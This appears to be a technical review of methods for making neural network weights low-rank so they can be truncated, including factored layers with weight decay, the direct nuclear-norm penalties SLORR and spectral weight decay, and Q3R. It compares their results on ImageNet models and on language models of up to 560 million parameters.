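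Feed-forward decay has a larger effect than attention decay, so it is reasonable to tune it first. S is a better guide than λ when borrowing settings from a run with a different length or learning rate. The value of 1.0 that worked best for fine-tuning applied to the whole model, so it is not a recommendation for attention alone. The optimiser also affects rank. Andriianov and colleagues found that at the same ordinary decay of 0.1, Muon and SOAP, two optimisers that take account of matrix structure, left weight matrices with higher effective rank than the other optimisers they tried.

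### Expecting less from added factors

An attention head already multiplies its query and key matrices, so weight decay penalizes the rank of their product, just as it would in a feed-forward layer with an added second factor. Splitting each of the two matrices into two factors makes a product of four, which lowers the Schatten exponent p from 1 to 1/2 but makes zero a local minimum. Raising the weight decay on the original two matrices is simpler and takes no extra memory.

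Added factors also penalise something different because they usually act on the stacked query matrix of all heads, which encourages the heads to read the same input directions. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) found low-rank structure within individual heads but not across the stacked matrix. Factoring only the attention layers made vision transformers easier to truncate in Alkhouri and colleagues' tests but mostly did not help in Ghosh and colleagues' tests, so the feed-forward layers are the better place to start.

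### Measuring and truncating the product

The spectrum of W_Q or W_K alone can be misleading about their product. In a balanced pair, each matrix's singular values are the square roots of the product's, so values of 1 and 0.01 in the product appear as 1 and 0.1 in each matrix. If the pair is not balanced, the strong directions of one matrix may line up with the weak directions of the other, which is not visible in either spectrum.

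Each head's product can be measured without forming the full d by d matrix:

```
for each head:
    Q1, R1 = qr(W_K transposed)          # R1 is d_h by d_h
    Q2, R2 = qr(W_Q transposed)
    U, s, Vt = svd(R1 · R2 transposed)   # s: singular values of the product
```

The resulting rank should be divided by d_h, since at most d_h singular values can be nonzero. In grouped-query attention, several query matrices share one key matrix. Decay then penalises the nuclear norm of W_Kᵀ times all those query matrices placed side by side, so studies of the effect of decay should measure that larger product.

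Any reduction in the rank of a head's product saves space, because the head already stores two thin matrices. Truncating an ordinary layer splits one matrix into two, which adds a multiplication and saves space only below a break-even rank. Going from rank 64 to 32 in the 125-million-parameter model would cut a head's query and key weights from 96,768 to 48,384. The new matrices are √s_r·Vt_r·Q2ᵀ for the queries and √s_r·U_rᵀ·Q1ᵀ for the keys, where the subscript r marks the r largest singular values and their directions. The scores must still be divided by the square root of the original head dimension.

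This is exact only if no other operation comes between the two matrices. Rotary embeddings and QK-norm come between the query and key matrices, so truncating the query-key product can change the attention scores even when the dropped singular values are zero. Neither operation comes between the value and output matrices, so the procedure still works there.

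## Penalising singular values directly instead of adding layers

Weight decay on two factors amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, so the same penalty can be applied directly to the original weight matrix without adding a second factor. Applying it directly used to be slow because it required a singular value decomposition of every layer. Two methods from 2026, SLORR (July) and spectral weight decay (October), need only a few extra matrix multiplications. SLORR clearly beat two-factor training on image networks that were already trained. Both methods make language models much easier to truncate, but they raise the loss before truncation.

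### The cost of a decomposition at every step

In *Compression-aware Training of Deep Networks*, Alvarez and Salzmann (2017) applied the nuclear-norm penalty after each pass through the data. They decomposed every layer's matrix, subtracted the same constant from all its singular values, and set any negative results to zero. On a compact version of ResNet-50, truncation removed 20.6% of the parameters from the penalised network and 4% from one trained without the penalty. The penalised network was slightly more accurate, at 75.0% against 74.7%. On a character-recognition task, truncation shrank the unpenalised network from 3.7 million parameters to 3.6 million and the penalised one to 0.73 million, at about the same accuracy.

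One decomposition per pass adds little to training time, but small singular values can grow back between decompositions. Timings by González-Martínez and Liu imply that decomposing all the layers of ViT-L/16 takes about 6.3 seconds, while an ordinary training step takes 0.64 seconds, so training with a decomposition at every step would take about eleven times as long. In *Smooth Model Compression without Fine-Tuning*, Runkel, Kuete Meli and colleagues (2025) still described the nuclear-norm penalty as computationally demanding. Besides using it, they tried penalties that need less computation and keep the weights of neighbouring output channels similar.

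Q3R, which Ghosh and colleagues proposed in 2025, penalises a stand-in for the rank, computed from a stored decomposition that is refreshed periodically. Refreshing it every 5 steps, as Ghosh and colleagues did, made ViT-L/16 take 3.1 times as long to train, but refreshing it every 300 steps added only 14% to the training time. In tests on ViT-B/16, González-Martínez and Liu found that the longer interval worked about as well. Q3R is harder to tune, because it needs a target rank as well as a penalty strength.

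### Computing the gradient without singular values

If W = UΣVᵀ, with only the non-zero singular values included, the gradient of its nuclear norm is UVᵀ. This is W with all those singular values replaced by 1, because the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so raising any one of them slightly raises the norm by the same amount.

Matrix multiplication can produce UVᵀ without computing U, Σ or V separately. The product WWᵀW equals UΣ³Vᵀ, so it has the same singular vectors as W and the cubes of its singular values. The matrix 1.5W − 0.5WWᵀW therefore turns each singular value σ into 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, which is closer to 1 for any σ between 0 and 1. Repeating this from σ = 0.1 gives 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 1.00. Dividing W by its Frobenius norm beforehand ensures that no singular value exceeds 1, and does not change UVᵀ.

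SLORR and spectral weight decay use faster polynomials of degree five, which SLORR applies six times and spectral weight decay five times. The optimiser Muon processes its gradients in the same way. The nuclear norm then takes almost no extra computation, since multiplying W and UVᵀ entry by entry and adding up the results gives the sum of the singular values.

González-Martínez and Liu prove that the relative error in the nuclear norm is at most (1 − ℓ²)^(3ᵀ), where T is the number of repetitions and ℓ is the smallest non-zero singular value after scaling. At their settings, ℓ = 0.001 and T = 6, this bound is 0.9993, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. With the same ℓ, it would take 14 repetitions to bring the bound below 1%.

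Their experiment is more reassuring. With 60% of the parameters kept, a penalised ViT-B/16 reached 79.5% accuracy with six repetitions and 79.4% with ten. Four repetitions gave only 3.8%, far worse than no penalty, so reducing the repetitions to save time is risky.

For a 768 by 768 layer and a batch of 1,024 images, six repetitions add about 2.3% to the arithmetic needed to train the layer. Measured training time for the whole of ViT-B/16 rose by 3.7%. Two added factors increase training time less but use more memory.

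### What each method does to the singular values

SLORR adds a penalty on every chosen weight matrix to the training loss. González-Martínez and Liu offer two versions. SLORR-Nuc uses the nuclear norm, and SLORR-Hoyer uses

(‖W‖∗ / ‖W‖)²,

where ‖W‖∗ is the nuclear norm and ‖W‖ the Frobenius norm. This ratio is 1 for a matrix of rank one and r for a matrix with r equal singular values. Multiplying W by a constant does not change it, so the penalty cannot be lowered by shrinking the whole matrix. A small step on the Hoyer penalty alone shrinks singular values below ‖W‖²/‖W‖∗ and enlarges those above it.

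Spectral weight decay, from Andriianov and colleagues, replaces the usual weight decay in the optimiser. The optimiser first takes its step on the data loss, which gives a matrix Z. The method then computes UVᵀ for Z and sets

W ← Z − ηλUVᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and λ the penalty strength. Because this happens after the optimiser's step, Adam does not rescale the penalty entry by entry, as it does when the penalty is part of the loss.

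The table shows how the Hoyer penalty differs from ordinary weight decay for a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.1. It leaves out the data loss, and the Hoyer step size is chosen to lower the smaller singular value by 0.05.

| Rule | 1 becomes | 0.1 becomes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decay, multiply by 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 10 |
| Nuclear norm, subtract 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Hoyer | 1.005 | 0.05 | 20 |

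A second subtraction of 0.05 leaves 0.90 and 0, a matrix of rank one, while further scaling leaves the ratio at 10.

Spectral weight decay can overshoot, because it subtracts the full amount even from singular values smaller than that amount. Subtracting 0.05 from 0.03 gives −0.02, which is a singular value of 0.02 with its direction reversed. Small values therefore hover near zero instead of settling there. This seems harmless, based on a comparison with exact thresholding that Andriianov and colleagues ran on a language model with 124 million parameters. Both methods reached nearly the same effective rank, and exact thresholding ended with a higher validation loss.

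The direct penalty also shrinks small singular values faster than weight decay on two factors does, although both have the same minima. Under gradient descent with small steps and no gradient from the data loss, weight decay on two balanced factors lowers a singular value σ at a rate of 2λσ, which slows as σ shrinks, while the direct penalty lowers it at a constant rate of λ. Reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes about 23 times as long with two factors, which matters most in short runs.

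### SLORR against added layers on ImageNet

González-Martínez and Liu compared SLORR, Q3R and two-factor LoRITa in more than 150 ImageNet runs. They continued training three already trained networks for 30 epochs and trained ResNet-18 from scratch for 110. The table gives accuracy in per cent after truncation without fine-tuning. Each entry is the method's best result across all settings tried and, for SLORR, across all its versions.

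| Network | Start | Parameters kept | No penalty | LoRITa, N = 2 | SLORR | Q3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Trained | 54% | 40.3 | 40.3 | 72.9 | 72.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Trained | 51% | 17.8 | 48.3 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | Trained | 50% | 63.5 | 67.2 | 80.1 | – |
| ResNet-18 | Scratch | 52% | 1.5 | 55.7 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Scratch | 81% | 25.7 | 67.1 | 63.9 | 65.9 |

On the already trained networks, LoRITa gained much less than the direct penalties, and it gave no improvement on ResNet-50. When ResNet-18 was trained from scratch, LoRITa came much closer to the direct penalties, and it was the best of the three methods when 81% of the parameters were kept.

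The length of the runs probably explains part of this. On ResNet-50, the strongest decay tried for LoRITa was 0.5. Multiplying this by the sum of the learning rates gives an S of about 0.5, which is below the level at which compressibility clearly improved on ResNet-18. Stronger decay might have helped there, but on ViT-B/16, at the higher of two learning rates, raising the decay from 0.05 to 1 cut LoRITa's accuracy from 48.3% to 0.2%. Most of LoRITa's gain on that network came from training on factors rather than from the decay, since a decay of 0.0001 already gave 47.1%.

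Before truncation, the SLORR settings in the half-size rows were between 1.7 points (ViT-L/16) and 4.3 points (ResNet-18) less accurate than training without a penalty. SLORR also had more chances to do well, since its ResNet-50 figure is the best of 18 runs and LoRITa's is the best of 7. The extra runs can't explain the large gaps on trained networks, though. González-Martínez and Liu write that their results are not "a definitive ranking of all methods", and different networks favoured different versions of SLORR. They also didn't test LoRITa with three factors.

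### Language models

González-Martínez and Liu trained Llama-type models with SLORR-Hoyer on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the ratio that uses computing power most efficiently. They truncated the models with SVD-LLM, which accounts for the inputs. The table gives the perplexity for each share of block weights kept.

| Parameters | λ | Not truncated | 90% kept | 70% kept | 50% kept |
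|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0 | 20.0 | 22.9 | 29.0 | 52.8 |
| 135 million | 0.00001 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 23.1 | 31.7 |
| 135 million | 0.00005 | 23.5 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 25.4 |
| 560 million | 0 | 12.6 | 14.3 | 18.2 | 36.6 |
| 560 million | 0.000005 | 13.4 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| 560 million | 0.00001 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 14.4 | 15.9 |

At 560 million parameters, the penalty raises perplexity by 6% to 9% before truncation. The ordinary model is therefore better for anyone who will use it at full size, but the penalised models are already ahead once truncation removes a tenth of the block weights. When it removes half, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage (the LAMBADA test) falls from 36.4% to 13.9% for the ordinary model, but only from 35.9% to 32.8% for the model with the weaker penalty.

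Andriianov and colleagues tested spectral weight decay on models of 124, 257 and 500 million parameters. On the 257-million-parameter model, a λ of 0.7 reduced the mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.1%. They also measured how far each model could shrink before its loss exceeded that of the best untruncated model by a fixed percentage. With a 4% limit, the largest model could shrink by a factor of 1.89 with spectral weight decay and 1.14 with ordinary weight decay.

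A 4% loss budget allows perplexity to rise by 13% at a loss of 3, because loss is the logarithm of perplexity. By the same measure, SLORR's 560-million-parameter model could lose about 30% of its block weights, and the ordinary model less than 10%. The two studies chose ranks differently and only one tried many penalty strengths, which may be why SLORR looks weaker on these figures.

Longer training makes models harder to compress. González-Martínez and Liu also trained the smaller model on eight times as many tokens. Without a penalty, its perplexity before compression improved from 20.0 to 15.9, but its perplexity with half the block weights kept worsened from 52.8 to 106.4. With a λ of 0.00001, perplexity at half the block weights worsened from 31.7 to 48.4, but at 80% it improved from 21.9 to 20.3. Many released models are trained for much longer than this, so their compression gains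 could be smaller than those in the table.

The penalty's effect also depends on the optimiser. Andriianov and colleagues needed a λ of 0.8 with Adam, 0.4 with Muon and 4 with Lion to reach a mean effective rank of about 300. With Muon, lowering the rank raised the loss steeply.

### Training on wrong labels

If low rank leaves fewer directions for fitting noise, a direct penalty should help when many training labels are wrong. Andriianov and colleagues replaced between 10% and 60% of the labels at random and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test data. These are the results in per cent at 60%:

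| Model and task | Squared penalty | Spectral weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 45.8 | 63.6 |
| Recurrent network, MNIST | 51.2 | 65.6 |
| BERT, AG News | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| BERT, DBpedia | 96.7 | 97.9 |
| BERT, Yahoo Answers | 61.3 | 65.9 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 38.6 | 42.8 |

For BERT, both penalties acted on the change from the pretrained weights. The MNIST gains are large, but the training set had only 3,000 images and training ran for a fixed 60 passes, which gave the networks time to memorise the wrong labels. When 10% of the labels were wrong, spectral weight decay did no better on the perceptron than no decay.

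Andriianov and colleagues assume that no clean validation data are available for choosing when to stop training, yet they used such data to choose the penalty strengths. Someone with only noisy labels could not tune the method this way. The results are more direct evidence that low rank limits memorisation than the accuracy gains from added layers, which easier optimisation could also explain.

### Starting from a finished model

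Most people who want a smaller language model already have a trained one, but lowering its rank afterwards is much harder than doing so during pretraining. Andriianov and colleagues fine-tuned a 124-million-parameter model with spectral weight decay on 32.8 million tokens, about 1.3% of its pretraining data. The rank barely changed until λ was far above the values used in pretraining. At the same effective rank, the fine-tuned model had substantially higher loss than a model penalised throughout pretraining.

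In a separate fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps, the effective rank fell by 15.9% and the loss rose by 2.46%. During pretraining of the 257-million-parameter model, the penalty cut effective rank by 54% and raised the loss by less than half as much. At similar loss, the fine-tuned model had a lower effective rank than one prepared with Prehab, a fine-tuning method for the same purpose. But Prehab lowers the rank of weights rescaled by their inputs, so comparing the plain weights puts it at a disadvantage.

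González-Martínez and Liu also had difficulty fine-tuning language models toward low rank without harming their general abilities. Their image networks adapted much better, possibly because they were retrained far more, with 30 passes through ImageNet. For an already trained language model, it seems safer to choose the ranks carefully, truncate in a way that accounts for the inputs, and then fine-tune.

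### Choosing between the methods

| | Added layers, N = 2 | Direct penalty without decompositions | Truncation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training time | About 1% | 4% to 8% on large image models, about 1% on language models | None |
| Extra memory, ViT-L/16 | 2.0 GB | Up to 1.2 GB | None |
| Ease of use | Replace the layers, then multiply them out; any optimiser with weight decay | Add a short routine to the loss or the optimiser; layers stay as they are | Nothing to change in training |
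| Finished image models | Little or no gain in most tests | Large gains | Works for mild compression |
| Finished language models | No tests | High loss for a modest fall in rank | Works, best with input-aware methods |
| Main evidence | Small image and speech models, mixed results on ImageNet | ImageNet and language models up to 560 million parameters, mostly from the methods' own developers | Language models up to 13 billion parameters |

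On current evidence, the direct penalty is the better choice for pretraining a language model that will later be truncated. Added layers are more practical when the training code is awkward to change, because their penalty is the optimiser's existing weight decay. This advantage is modest, since SLORR also works with a standard optimiser and needs only an extra term in the loss.

Added layers have a more distinctive advantage when there are three or more factors. Weight decay then acts as a Schatten penalty with p below 1, which shrinks large singular values less than the nuclear norm does. The gradient of this penalty multiplies each singular direction by σ^(p−1), so it can't be computed from UVᵀ alone. SLORR-Hoyer also shrinks large singular values less, but González-Martínez and Liu warn that too strong a penalty can make training unstable, especially in this version. Training with three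 factors can get stuck at zero, and nobody has yet compared it with SLORR.
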